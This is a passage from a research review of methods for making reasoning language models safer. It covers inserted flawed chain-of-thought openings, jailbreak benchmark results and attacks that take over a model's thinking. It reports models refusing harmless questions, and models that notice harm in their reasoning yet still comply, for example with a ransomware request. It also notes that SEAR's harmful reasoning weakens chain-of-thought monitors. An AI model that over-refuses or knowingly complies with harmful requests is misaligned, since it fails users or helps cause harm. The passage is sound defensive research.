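The model writes 16 responses to each prompt. A guard model scores the answers to harmful requests, another model checks that harmless requests received help, and mathematics answers are either right or wrong. The reward ignores the reasoning. As in the algorithm that the IPO team criticized, each response i gets an advantage A_i, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average. Training then maximizes

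J = (1/N) Σ Σ min(ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 0.8, 1.28) A_i), summed over responses i and tokens t > ℓ,

where ρ_it is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, N is the number of tokens counted, and ℓ is the length of the inserted opening (zero if there is none). Clipping keeps any single update small. The condition t > ℓ means that the model never learns to write the flawed opening itself, only what should come after it.

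The flawed openings probably also help with blunt harmful requests. These requests soon become too easy for the model to learn from in this kind of training, but starting from a flawed opening makes them hard again.

### RECAP's results

The next table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings. Each cell gives the result for R1-8B, then R1-14B, and higher is better. Fortress contains expert-written jailbreaks about national security and public safety.

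| Test | Untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.8 / 68.7 | 68.1 / 69.7 | 77.0 / 82.7 | 96.8 / 99.0 | 99.7 / 99.0 |
| With a flawed opening | 45.1 / 49.2 | 60.4 / 55.0 | 59.4 / 59.1 | 79.2 / 80.5 | 98.7 / 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 / 34.4 | 46.6 / 53.3 | 75.5 / 74.5 | 72.9 / 77.6 | 88.8 / 91.7 |
| Fortress | 60.8 / 57.9 | 65.6 / 63.2 | 78.5 / 79.1 | 68.9 / 67.9 | 86.8 / 80.2 |
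| XSTest (safe questions) | 90.4 / 96.0 | 90.4 / 96.0 | 78.4 / 86.4 | 78.0 / 96.8 | 91.9 / 96.8 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 / 86.4 | 79.4 / 89.6 | 81.8 / 87.2 | 82.2 / 88.8 | 83.6 / 90.0 |

RECAP trains on flawed openings, so its near-perfect scores with them are the least surprising result. The gains on WildJailbreak and Fortress matter more, because those tests don't insert anything into the model's thinking. RECAP also avoided the over-refusal that ordinary reinforcement learning caused in R1-8B. If we pair WildJailbreak with XSTest and count safe responses to jailbreaks as refusals, d′ for R1-8B is 1.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.6 after RECAP. For R1-14B, the figures are 2.6 and 3.2. Unlike most of the methods so far, RECAP made the models much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

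Three people rated 250 responses and judged 82.0% safe after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92.8% after RECAP. GPT-4o's figures were within a percentage point of theirs, so the improvement doesn't depend on one judge. The openings don't have to come from R1-7B either, because Qwen3-4B did about equally well with openings from Llama-3.2-1B.

Peng and colleagues also tried *safe* openings on harmful requests, which produced a less safe model than training with no openings at all. They suggest that the model could earn the reward just by continuing the good reasoning, so it never learned to correct bad reasoning. This is the paper's best evidence for the idea behind RECAP, because only the kind of opening was changed. But when every harmful prompt had a flawed opening, the model didn't learn to begin safely by itself, and flawed openings of 700 words worked less well than those of 500.

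RECAP adds no overhead when the model runs. After RECAP, R1-14B's thinking was about 18% longer on StrongREJECT than after ordinary reinforcement learning (262 tokens compared with 222) and 6% shorter on MATH500. Training takes much more compute than SAFEPATH or SafeKey, with 32 GPUs for the 8B model and 64 for the 14B model.

### Recovery without an aha moment

On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of responses from RECAP-trained models contained self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the thinking began with a flawed opening, the first reflection could come at almost any point in the text that followed, but it came more often in the first quarter (31.1% of the time) than in the last (12.0%).

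But the model doesn't always recover by explicitly rejecting the inserted opening. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the inserted opening is "I should refuse answering the question as it is unsafe." The RECAP model then writes that it won't provide instructions but will offer alternatives, which are ways of stopping a Python process. The user gets the right answer, although the model never writes that refusing would have been a mistake.

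Peng and colleagues tested RECAP against attackers who knew about the defence, which few researchers in this area have done. In the first attack, the attacker writes the entire chain of thought, so the model has to answer immediately. RECAP's answers were safe 98.1% of the time on R1-8B and 96.5% on R1-14B, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In the second, the attacker keeps sending the model back to the same flawed opening. After three rounds, 97.4% of RECAP's answers were safe, compared with 69.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

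The first result is good for safety, but it counts somewhat against the explanation that self-reflection makes the model safe. The model had no chance to reflect in its thinking, yet its safety barely dropped. RECAP must have taught it to refuse in the answer even when its reasoning favors complying.

Both attacks also resemble RECAP's training, because they use a weak model's flawed reasoning about blunt requests. Jailbreaks that work through the prompt succeeded more often. Three versions of an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded between 15% and 21% of the time on R1-8B, and an automated search (GCG) succeeded 12% of the time. That search aimed for a compliant start to the reasoning, which RECAP trains models to overcome, so a search aimed at the final answer would be a harder test.

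### Self-ReSET: learning from the model's own failures

RECAP prepares its openings before training starts. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a fixed set like this covers only a small part of what can go wrong, and that a model's mistakes change as it improves. Its method instead collects unsafe reasoning from the model during training. (This is not the team that built RealSafe-R1 and IPO.)

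In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a message that impersonates a bank. The model restates the request, raises the possibility that it is for a staff training exercise, and begins its plan with "The message should sound urgent". Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that labels every token, rates the text as safe up to "should" and unsafe from "sound" onwards. Self-ReSET counts the reasoning as a failure if two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe. It then cuts the text at the first unsafe token and saves the request and the reasoning up to "sound" in a buffer.

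At a later training step, the model continues from the saved text 16 times. The reward for an answer y to a request x is

r(x, y) = 1 if x is harmful and y is safe,

r(x, y) = 1 if x is harmless and y is safe and not a refusal,

r(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

If four of the 16 continuations recover and refuse, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Those four get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58, so training makes recovery more likely.

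The buffer holds 256 of these beginnings and discards the oldest when it is full. Training uses saved beginnings first, and ordinary prompts only when none are left. Failures that start from a saved beginning don't go back into the buffer, which prevents errors from compounding.

The guard model is less accurate than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They conclude that false alarms are rare because 94.2% of the partial chains of thought it flagged were unsafe according to GPT-4o. But nearly nine in ten of the 2,935 test items were unsafe, so even random flags would have been right nearly nine times in ten. Their published counts imply that the guard flagged about 30% of the safe items and missed about 35% of the unsafe ones. Self-ReSET can probably tolerate these errors, because a false alarm only gives the model an ordinary starting point to practise from, and with 16 attempts per prompt the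 guard has many chances to catch a common mistake.

The paper illustrates the trained behavior with a request for a way to fool a breathalyser, disguised as a puzzle. The original R1-8B works on the puzzle and produces a method, though it would make the device register alcohol that isn't there, which wouldn't help a drunk driver. The Self-ReSET model first calls the request "a bit concerning", but then drifts into speculating that the user may be a student curious about countermeasures. It refuses only after a second objection a few sentences later, when it notes that the request looks like a trick question and considers how people could misuse the answer.

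### Self-ReSET's results

Zhang and colleagues trained R1-7B, R1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the three models' scores in that order, and higher is better. AIME 2024 scores are averages over 16 attempts.

| Training | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 / 48.8 / 56.0 | 49.6 / 48.0 / 48.9 | 91.2 / 96.4 / 98.8 | 91.0 / 87.0 / 91.6 | 51.9 / 44.4 / 60.0 |
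| SafeChain | 59.6 / 64.0 / 66.8 | 53.5 / 57.3 / 56.0 | 99.6 / 100 / 100 | 89.7 / 82.0 / 84.4 | 46.5 / 37.5 / 39.0 |
| STAR-1 | 75.0 / 84.0 / 75.0 | 69.0 / 72.6 / 72.9 | 73.6 / 85.2 / 87.6 | 88.1 / 85.4 / 83.5 | 49.0 / 47.1 / 46.0 |
| Ordinary RL | 70.5 / 87.8 / 82.8 | 66.4 / 74.2 / 62.7 | 95.2 / 91.2 / 98.5 | 91.2 / 87.5 / 91.7 | 50.2 / 46.5 / 60.0 |
| RECAP | 74.9 / 93.0 / 80.2 | 69.5 / 81.5 / 62.5 | 94.0 / 94.4 / 96.2 | 91.0 / 88.1 / 91.8 | 52.1 / 43.5 / 62.1 |
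| Self-ReSET | 91.3 / 94.6 / 95.1 | 82.4 / 87.7 / 77.2 | 96.4 / 98.4 / 96.4 | 91.1 / 87.3 / 91.8 | 52.9 / 47.1 / 62.3 |

Self-ReSET and STAR-1 both scored between 97.5% and 100% on direct requests from StrongREJECT. Self-ReSET's advantage is on jailbreaks. Only Qwen3-8B became more likely to refuse safe questions, and the increase was slight. When WildJailbreak is again paired with XSTest, d′ is higher with Self-ReSET than with ordinary reinforcement learning: 3.2 against 2.2 on R1-7B, 3.8 against 2.5 on R1-8B, and 3.5 against 3.1 on Qwen3-8B. Self-ReSET kept mathematics scores level with the original models', while SafeChain cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score by 21 points and STAR-1 cut it by 14.

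RECAP looks weaker in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. On Qwen3-8B, it was slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on both sets of jailbreaks, whereas Peng and colleagues found a gain of about 10 points on WildJailbreak with Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild RECAP because its code was not yet public. They also used different training prompts and a reward of 0 or 1 instead of RECAP's graded safety reward. The change in reward can't fully explain the difference, because RECAP still beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 9 points on WildJailbreak when Peng and colleagues used a binary reward.

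The most useful comparison is on R1-7B, because RECAP's openings for harmful requests come from that model. Both methods therefore taught R1-7B to recover from its own reasoning, and Self-ReSET still did 16 points better on WildJailbreak, so the gap can't be due to whose reasoning was used. Self-ReSET's continual updating may help, or the cut at the first unsafe token may be easier to learn from than 500 words of bad reasoning. Training Self-ReSET with a fixed buffer would show how much the updating contributes.

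The models still had difficulty recovering after long stretches of unsafe reasoning. Zhang and colleagues began the models' reasoning on WildJailbreak prompts with unsafe passages of different lengths. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Unsafe opening | R1-7B, RECAP | R1-7B, Self-ReSET | Qwen3-8B, RECAP | Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 38.9 | 74.8 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
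| 250 tokens | 21.4 | 55.0 | 45.3 | 84.9 |
| Full chain of thought | 14.5 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Zhang and colleagues describe Self-ReSET's recovery as stable across lengths. That is true of Qwen3-8B but not of R1-7B, which lost almost half of its safe answers. RECAP also scores far below the 98% it achieved in its own paper when the attacker controlled all of the thinking. That paper used blunt requests, while this test used jailbreaks that had already misled a model, which suggests that the disguise in the prompt still matters after the thinking has gone wrong.

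The hardest test used H-CoT, a collection of attacks that make harmful reasoning look innocent. With Self-ReSET, R1-7B responded safely to 23.5% of the attacks and R1-8B to 37%. No other method exceeded 10.5%, but most of the attacks still worked on models trained with Self-ReSET.

These tests also didn't include an attacker who knew of the defence. H-CoT predates Self-ReSET. The percentages in the test with unsafe openings are consistent with a single set of openings for each model family (131 for R1-7B), so the untrained model probably wrote them. An informed attacker would look for reasoning that the trained model fails to recover from.

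### SEAR: rewarding harmful thoughts

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (June 2026), Kim and Kumar train a model to produce harmful reasoning on purpose, whereas RECAP and Self-ReSET treat such reasoning as an accident to recover from. They argue that a model can't resolve an ambiguous request if it refuses as soon as it considers a harmful interpretation. They want the model to think through that interpretation and still answer safely, just as reasoning models can back out of a wrong approach in mathematics.

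To check whether current models do this, they first gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four open models, including Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the reasoning stayed safe throughout, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too.

Their method, SEAR, uses OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text from 0 to 1 for several categories of harm. If M(·) is the highest of these scores, the rewards for a harmful prompt with reasoning z and answer y are

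r_h(z) = min(M(z), 0.3) and r_s(y) = 1 − M(y).

The first reward grows as the reasoning becomes more harmful, but only up to 0.3. The cap leaves the model no incentive to go further, but the model is not penalized if it does. The second reward grows as the answer becomes safer. For harmless prompts, the model gets a single reward for a helpful answer.

Kim and Kumar first applied the sum of r_h and r_s to the whole response. This failed because safe answers are much easier to learn than harmful reasoning. Once nearly every answer was safe, r_s no longer distinguished between responses, so only r_h still affected training. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. They then skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score. This made the reasoning less harmful, because safe answers usually follow safe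 reasoning in these models, so rewarding safe answers also reinforced safe reasoning.

The final version gives the reasoning tokens an advantage based on r_h and the answer tokens a separate one based on r_s. The table shows the difference for two invented responses to the same harmful prompt.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reward, r_h | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Answer reward, r_s | 0.60 | 0.90 |
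| Total | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Shared advantage, all tokens | −1 | +1 |
| Separate advantage, reasoning tokens | +1 | −1 |
| Separate advantage, answer tokens | −1 | +1 |

With a shared reward, B scores higher, so the model learns to copy both B's cautious reasoning and its safe answer. Separate rewards teach the model to combine A's reasoning with B's answer.

Neither reward directly trains the model to switch from harmful to safe reasoning. One is for reasoning that is harmful at some point, and the other is for a safe answer, regardless of what came before. In the paper's example, however, the model writes in its reasoning that it should refuse. This habit may come from earlier training, since Kim and Kumar chose a starting model that already explored in this way.

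### SEAR against TARS

The main comparison for SEAR is with TARS, which Kim and Kumar developed with two colleagues in 2025. TARS also uses reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but it rewards only the final answer. SEAR starts from the same fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model to which TARS applied reinforcement learning.

Kim and Kumar combine two rates, each between 0 and 1, into the score √((D² + C²)/2). D is the rate of defence success against the automated attacks PAIR and GCG on requests from HarmBench. C is the compliance rate, the share of alarming but harmless prompts, drawn from three collections, that the model doesn't refuse.

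| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| TARS at 1.5B, retrained by Kim and Kumar | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B | 0.909 |
| SEAR's two rewards added together, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |

SEAR beat a version of TARS more than four times its size, but the gains are modest. The combined score is also a poor choice for studying over-refusal, because squaring the rates favours models that do well on one and badly on the other. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, compared with 0.50 under an ordinary average.

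SEAR also scored highest for safety when Kim and Kumar inserted harmful reasoning written by a model without safety training. On the Fortress prompts, it scored 0.815, compared with 0.769 for the retrained TARS, 0.798 for the model trained with the shared reward and 0.659 for Qwen3-32B. The scores come from the same Moderation API that supplied SEAR's reward, which may inflate the results for all three trained models. PAIR, GCG and the inserted reasoning all put pressure on the model's thinking, but Kim and Kumar tested no attack designed to target SEAR's tendency to turn back from unsafe reasoning.

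The results for RECAP and Self-ReSET weaken the argument that harmful exploration is needed. Neither method rewards harmful thoughts, yet both reduced over-refusal on R1-8B compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. No one has compared the three methods on the same model.

### Exploring more or less

*Beyond SFT* (December 2025) appears to contradict SEAR. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu trained R1-7B on STAR-1's prompts with reinforcement learning, using a reward for the whole response, and compared it with a version given ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1. They measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, at four words that often mark reflection: "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". They used the same text for both versions and the original R1-7B, which had written it.

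| Model | Unsafe prompts | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original R1-7B | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Fine-tuned on STAR-1 | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Safety training made the model more certain at these words on unsafe prompts, and reinforcement learning had the largest effect. On mathematics, reinforcement learning left the uncertainty almost unchanged. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model safer by suppressing unsafe exploration, while Kim and Kumar want more of that exploration.

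The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because "exploration" means something different in each. Jia and colleagues measure how many ways the text might continue, while Kim and Kumar measure how harmful the text is. As with SafeRemind's trigger, low entropy alone doesn't show whether the model is about to object or continue.

Jia and colleagues also use a different reward, which scores the reasoning and the answer together and so favours reasoning that is safe from the start. They don't report over-refusal, and one of their two safety tests, AIR-Bench, only counts refusals. Their model's score on it rose from 0.26 to 0.66, but some of that gain could come from the automatic refusal that Kim and Kumar set out to prevent. One could test this by running the trained model on XSTest and measuring SEAR's entropy at the same four words. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested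 no targeted attacks.

### When users can read the reasoning

SEAR's harmful thoughts are a problem wherever people can see them. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt contains a plan for blackmail. In its chain of thought, the model expands the plan with its own ideas, writes that this is illegal, returns to how to structure the threats, and only then decides to refuse. Its answer is a refusal with advice for victims. A service that displays the chain of thought, as DeepSeek's does, would show the user the expanded plan before the refusal.

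Kim and Kumar write that they care mainly about the final answer. Their short ethics statement acknowledges that the reasoning could be harmful but doesn't discuss who might read it. Companies that hide the chain of thought could use SEAR with less risk, but anyone running an open model can read all of the reasoning and stop the model before it refuses.

Reasoning models have this problem even without SEAR. Jia and colleagues found that R1-7B's complete output was markedly less safe than its answers alone. RECAP and Self-ReSET reward only the answer, so they don't penalize harmful reasoning, though they don't encourage it either. When RECAP's thinking began with a flawed opening, 37% of the first reflections came in the second half of the text the model wrote.

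SEAR also makes the reasoning harder to monitor. A guard model that reads the reasoning, as in SafeThink, relies on harmful reasoning being a sign of a harmful answer. SEAR weakens that link by design, so the guard would flag many responses that were going to end in a refusal.

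## When the model notices the danger and answers anyway

SEAR trains a model to produce harmful reasoning and then a safe answer. The opposite mismatch, in which a model recognizes the harm in its reasoning but gives a harmful answer anyway, is more dangerous. SafeKey had reported a hint of this when a model complied with a request and then judged its own restatement of that request to be unsafe. Later studies examined models' internals to find where recognizing the harm stops affecting the answer.

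### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe that turns the model's hidden state h_j at token j into a refusal score between 0 and 1:

P(refusal | h_j) = σ(w · h_j + b),

where w and b are learned and σ is the logistic function. The training data were 256 examples, with refusals of AdvBench requests on one side and ordinary chat replies on the other. The probe read the last token of each and classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. Yin and colleagues then applied it to every token of the prompt and the thinking.

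In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose during the thinking and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which consist of the end-of-thinking marker and the line breaks around it. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers, and safer models from the Phi and Qwen3 families showed little or none. When the researchers cut the thinking short, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often, which fits the ZeroThink results.

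They interpret this to mean that these models intend to refuse until something suppresses the intention at the last moment. The probe's results don't fully support this, because all the refusals in its training data answered harmful requests and all the other replies answered ordinary ones. A probe that detected only harmful subject matter would have done just as well on that data. The high score during the thinking may therefore reflect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse. At the closing tokens, the score seems to track refusal, since it stays high in the safer models when they read the same kind of request.

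### Heads that suppress refusal

The closing tokens are nearly identical in every response, so any information they carry about a particular request must come from earlier text, through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that lower the refusal score at those tokens. They tested each head by setting the output of all other heads in its layer to zero and applying the probe to what remained. Most heads had little effect, but a few, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score considerably.

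They then switched these heads off while the model ran. Removing 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%, and removing 10% more than doubled the refusal score. They didn't generate responses with 10% removed, because losing that many heads can make the output collapse.

This is better evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that changing these heads changes the answers. But a damaged model may also refuse more in general, or write text too garbled to be harmful. Switching off the same number of random heads, and asking the altered model harmless questions, would help rule out these explanations. Yin and colleagues don't recommend the method for practical use, since a head usually serves several purposes and other parts of the model can take over its function.

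### Repair with 700 examples

Their practical repair, Cliff-as-a-Judge, uses the cliff to choose training data. Each example gets a misalignment score, which is the refusal score on the plateau minus the score at the end of the thinking. A request that scores 0.9 on the plateau and 0.2 at the end gets 0.7, which makes it a good candidate for training. A request that goes from 0.9 to 0.85 is of little use. Yin and colleagues ranked 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set by this score and fine-tuned on the 700 with the largest drops.

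The table gives attack success on two tests and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, for R1-8B and then R1-7B.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| 21,566 chosen by keywords | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 43.4 |
| 5,616 chosen by a guard model | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
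| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

The 700 examples achieve most of the safety gain and reduce accuracy about half as much as the full set does. The table has no row for 700 randomly chosen examples. STAR-1's results with 1,000 examples, even lower-rated ones, suggest that a small set may be enough regardless of how it is chosen. Yin and colleagues did not test harmless questions that sound alarming or an attacker who knew about the repair.

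### Failing to see harm and failing to act on it

A model can give a harmful answer because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and helps anyway. The first problem requires better detection. Another reminder that the request is dangerous may not help much with the second, since the model already has that information.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind R2D, tried to separate the two in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which don't reason before answering, on 10,000 reasoning traces about mathematics, code and general problems. Although the traces contained nothing harmful, the share of harmful answers to 300 requests from HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% on the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% on the 7B model.

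Nearly all the harmful responses included a chain of thought. The 3B model wrote one in 46% of its responses, and 41.7% of those were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the rest. For the 7B model, 39.2% of responses with a chain of thought were harmful, compared with 4.2% of those without. The experiment did not control which responses included a chain of thought, so the kind of request may explain part of this gap.

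Of the harmful responses, 129 contained thinking, 58 from the 3B model and 71 from the 7B model. In that thinking, the models explicitly mentioned a safety or ethical concern in 67% of cases and presented the response as helping the user in more than 90%. When asked for ransomware, one model wrote that it needed to be careful and shouldn't assist, then supposed that the user might be curious. Its answer began with a disclaimer and then gave technical details.

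So a model can have a safety aha moment in its reasoning and still give a harmful answer. The 67% would be more informative alongside the percentage of refusals whose reasoning mentions safety. If that were 95%, for example, a mention of safety would still help predict a refusal. In the remaining third of the harmful responses, the reasoning raised no safety concern, so the model may have failed to recognize the harm in some of those cases.

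Zhu and colleagues also trained two probes, which avoid the ambiguity in Yin and colleagues' design. The first classified requests as harmful or harmless and was about 98% accurate before and after the fine-tuning. The second was used only on harmful requests and predicted whether the model would refuse. Before the fine-tuning, it did better than always guessing the more common outcome, but afterwards it did no better than that in any layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still detects harm but no longer acts on it.

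The first half of that conclusion holds for blunt requests, which are easy to distinguish from the everyday instructions used as harmless examples. The second half is weaker. The original 3B model complied with only about 26 of the 300 requests, which gives a probe few examples of compliance to learn from. The paper's introduction also says the refusal rate fell to chance level, but the 3B model still refused about 80% of the requests, and it was the probe's accuracy that fell to chance. Both probes read the end of the prompt, so the second probe may have failed because the model now thinks before answering and decides later. However, Ri and colleagues could often predict the decisions of other reasoning models from the first thinking token.

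The effect also depends on the model and the training data. Zhu and colleagues didn't reproduce it with Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or a different mathematics dataset. It also didn't appear in Qwen2.5-14B, which almost never produced any reasoning after the same training. The 67% therefore describes two small models with improvised reasoning, and the figure could be quite different for models that a company has trained at length.

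Zhu and colleagues' own repair adds a penalty during fine-tuning whenever hidden states move along a direction that separates refusals from compliance. Harmful answers fell back to 10.0% and 11.3%. But the 7B model reasoned in only 18% of its responses, down from 60%, and when it did reason, its responses were harmful as often as before. On the 3B model, 181 of the 270 responses counted as refusals were repetitive loops, and 56 of those contained some harmful content. They did not test for over-refusal or against an attacker who knew about the penalty.

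### Self-Guard: amplifying the effect of a safety prompt

If the model recognizes the danger but too weakly to change its answer, one could try to strengthen that recognition. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. It first puts a safety reminder before and after the user's request, telling the model to be a responsible AI and not to generate harmful or misleading content. It then measures the change this reminder causes in the hidden states and amplifies it.

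To find the direction of the change, they run 1,000 harmful requests from STAR-1 with and without the reminder and average the hidden states at the last token:

v = (average with the reminder) − (average without it).

When a user sends a request, the model reads it with the reminder, which gives a hidden state h′, and Self-Guard changes this to

h″ = h′ + λv.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and its averages were (1.4, 1.0) with the reminder and (1.0, 2.0) without. Then v = (0.4, −1.0). For a new request with h′ = (1.2, 1.1) and λ = 0.5, the result is (1.4, 0.6). Zheng and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in one layer of Qwen3-8B and λ = 0.3 in three layers of the 4B and 14B models. They applied the same change to every request, harmful or not.

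Each cell in the table gives the result with no defence, with the reminder alone, and with Self-Guard. The first five rows show the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The last row is the F1 score on XSTest, where higher is better.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 40.8 / 12.0 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 10.5 / 5.0 | 38.0 / 6.8 / 3.0 |
| SorryBench | 53.2 / 27.2 / 18.9 | 53.9 / 22.7 / 16.6 | 45.9 / 18.2 / 13.0 |
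| PAIR | 53.0 / 7.0 / 3.0 | 53.0 / 9.0 / 5.0 | 37.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 44.3 / 16.9 / 12.9 | 40.3 / 10.4 / 8.0 | 33.1 / 6.3 / 4.8 |
| Fortress | 52.0 / 24.4 / 17.4 | 52.2 / 19.2 / 16.0 | 47.2 / 14.4 / 11.2 |
| XSTest F1 | 86.1 / 92.5 / 89.3 | 83.1 / 92.6 / 92.0 | 87.1 / 93.1 / 91.0 |

The reminder alone accounts for at least three-quarters of the improvement on every test. The added change in hidden states helps further, but it also lowers the F1 score on XSTest for all three models. This drop most likely comes from the models refusing harmless questions they used to answer, since the change never made them comply with more harmful requests in the other tests. The F1 score doesn't show how many harmless questions they now refuse. Scores on MATH500 stayed within two points of the original, while the 4B and 14B models each solved two fewer of the 30 AIME problems.

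Zheng and colleagues attribute the results to an "awareness-compliance gap". With only the reminder, Qwen3-14B nearly always used a word such as "harmful" or "misleading" in its thinking, yet it refused noticeably less often. In their example, a user wants a blog post that promotes an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia and other disorders. The model writes that it must not spread harmful or misleading information, looks for a compromise, and produces the post with an invented success story. It refuses the same request when Self-Guard is applied.

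The gap is real in that example, but the measurement exaggerates it. The reminder contains the words "harmful" and "misleading", so a model that merely repeats its instructions counts as aware of the danger. A second measurement estimates how likely a refusal is right after such a word. It has a similar flaw because its list of refusal words includes "so" and "therefore", which can just as easily introduce a plan to help.

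Self-Guard needs access to the model's hidden states, so users of closed models can't apply it. Zheng and colleagues generated PAIR and GCG prompts for each model, but they report no attack designed to counter the reminder or the change in hidden states.

### Repeating the request after the thinking

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong et al., 2026) proposes a different explanation for why models lose sight of the danger. A long chain of thought may draw attention away from the original request, because every new token of reasoning competes with the prompt for a fixed total of attention. If every token had the same score, a 100-token prompt would receive half of the attention after 100 tokens of thinking and 2.4% after 4,000. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also encode position in a way that tends to weaken attention over long distances.

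They measured how much the model attends to the prompt and found that this attention falls as the thinking gets longer. They call the effect a structural inevitability, but that is too strong, because attention sinks show that a model can keep attending to distant tokens.

Their defence, Reasoning Residual Alignment (RRA), needs no training. It repeats the request after the model's thinking, immediately before the answer. Wu and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One is a fixed reminder to check that the response is safe and to refuse if the request is harmful. The other is a brief summary of the request followed by a similar instruction.

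The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B and then Qwen3-14B. Higher numbers are better. The first column is the average share of AdvBench requests refused under three kinds of jailbreak. The other columns show accuracy on harmless problems with an added distraction, either an irrelevant sentence or a story about a child asking a grandparent for help. LogicAsker is a set of logic questions.

| Text after the thinking | Jailbreaks refused | AIME, irrelevant sentence | AIME, family story | LogicAsker, irrelevant sentence |
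|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8 / 53.8 | 25.0 / 43.3 | 19.2 / 32.9 | 58.1 / 73.3 |
| Fixed reminder | 63.6 / 60.1 | 24.6 / 42.9 | 18.8 / 32.5 | 57.8 / 73.0 |
| Summary and instruction | 60.8 / 56.0 | 27.1 / 45.0 | 21.3 / 35.0 | 60.0 / 75.0 |
| Original request | 61.8 / 58.5 | 28.3 / 46.3 | 22.5 / 36.3 | 61.4 / 76.2 |

The fixed reminder works better for safety, while the repeated request works better for mathematics and logic. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reminder may distract the model from harmless problems, but there is very little evidence for this. The AIME percentages fit 240 answers per test, so a loss of 0.4 points is one answer. The summary also contains a safety instruction, yet it improved accuracy. Restating the problem seems to help, and the safety text seems to barely reduce accuracy. An obvious next test would be to use both the reminder and the request.

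None of these additions fully restores the safety lost through thinking. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B refused 74.7% of the same jailbreaks on average, so thinking lowered its refusal rate by about 18 points. Repeating the request recovers 5 of those points, and the fixed reminder recovers 7. The 14B results are harder to interpret because the figures in the first row are identical to the paper's figures for an attack that deliberately prolongs the reasoning, so the two models may have faced different conditions. Thinking also doesn't always reduce refusals much. On two of the three jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 refused about as often as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't think first.

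It isn't clear why repeating the request should make the model safer. The prompts in these tests contain a jailbreak and no safety instructions, so RRA repeats the jailbreak too. Perhaps the model understands a disguised request better on a second reading, after it has worked out the meaning. Alternatively, any interruption before the answer may help a little, as the remark about a restaurant did in the ReasoningGuard experiments. Replacing the repeated request with unrelated text of the same length would distinguish between these explanations.

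Wu and colleagues count RRA as adding no overhead because it introduces no new instructions, but the model still has to process the whole request again, which matters when the request includes a long document. Their tests on harmless requests include none that sound alarming, so RRA's effect on over-refusal is unknown. They also didn't test RRA against an attacker who knew about it, even though the attacker writes the text that RRA repeats.

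### SAVeR²: a reward for agreement

Self-Guard and RRA work while the model runs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead train the model with reinforcement learning so that its answer matches its thinking. For harmful requests, GPT-4o grades each response on four points, and the reward is their sum:

R = R_reasoning + R_harmless + R_consistency + R_useful.

The first term rewards thinking that explicitly assesses the danger. The second requires both the thinking and the answer to be free of harmful content, the third rewards agreement between them, and the fourth rewards a clear refusal with constructive advice.

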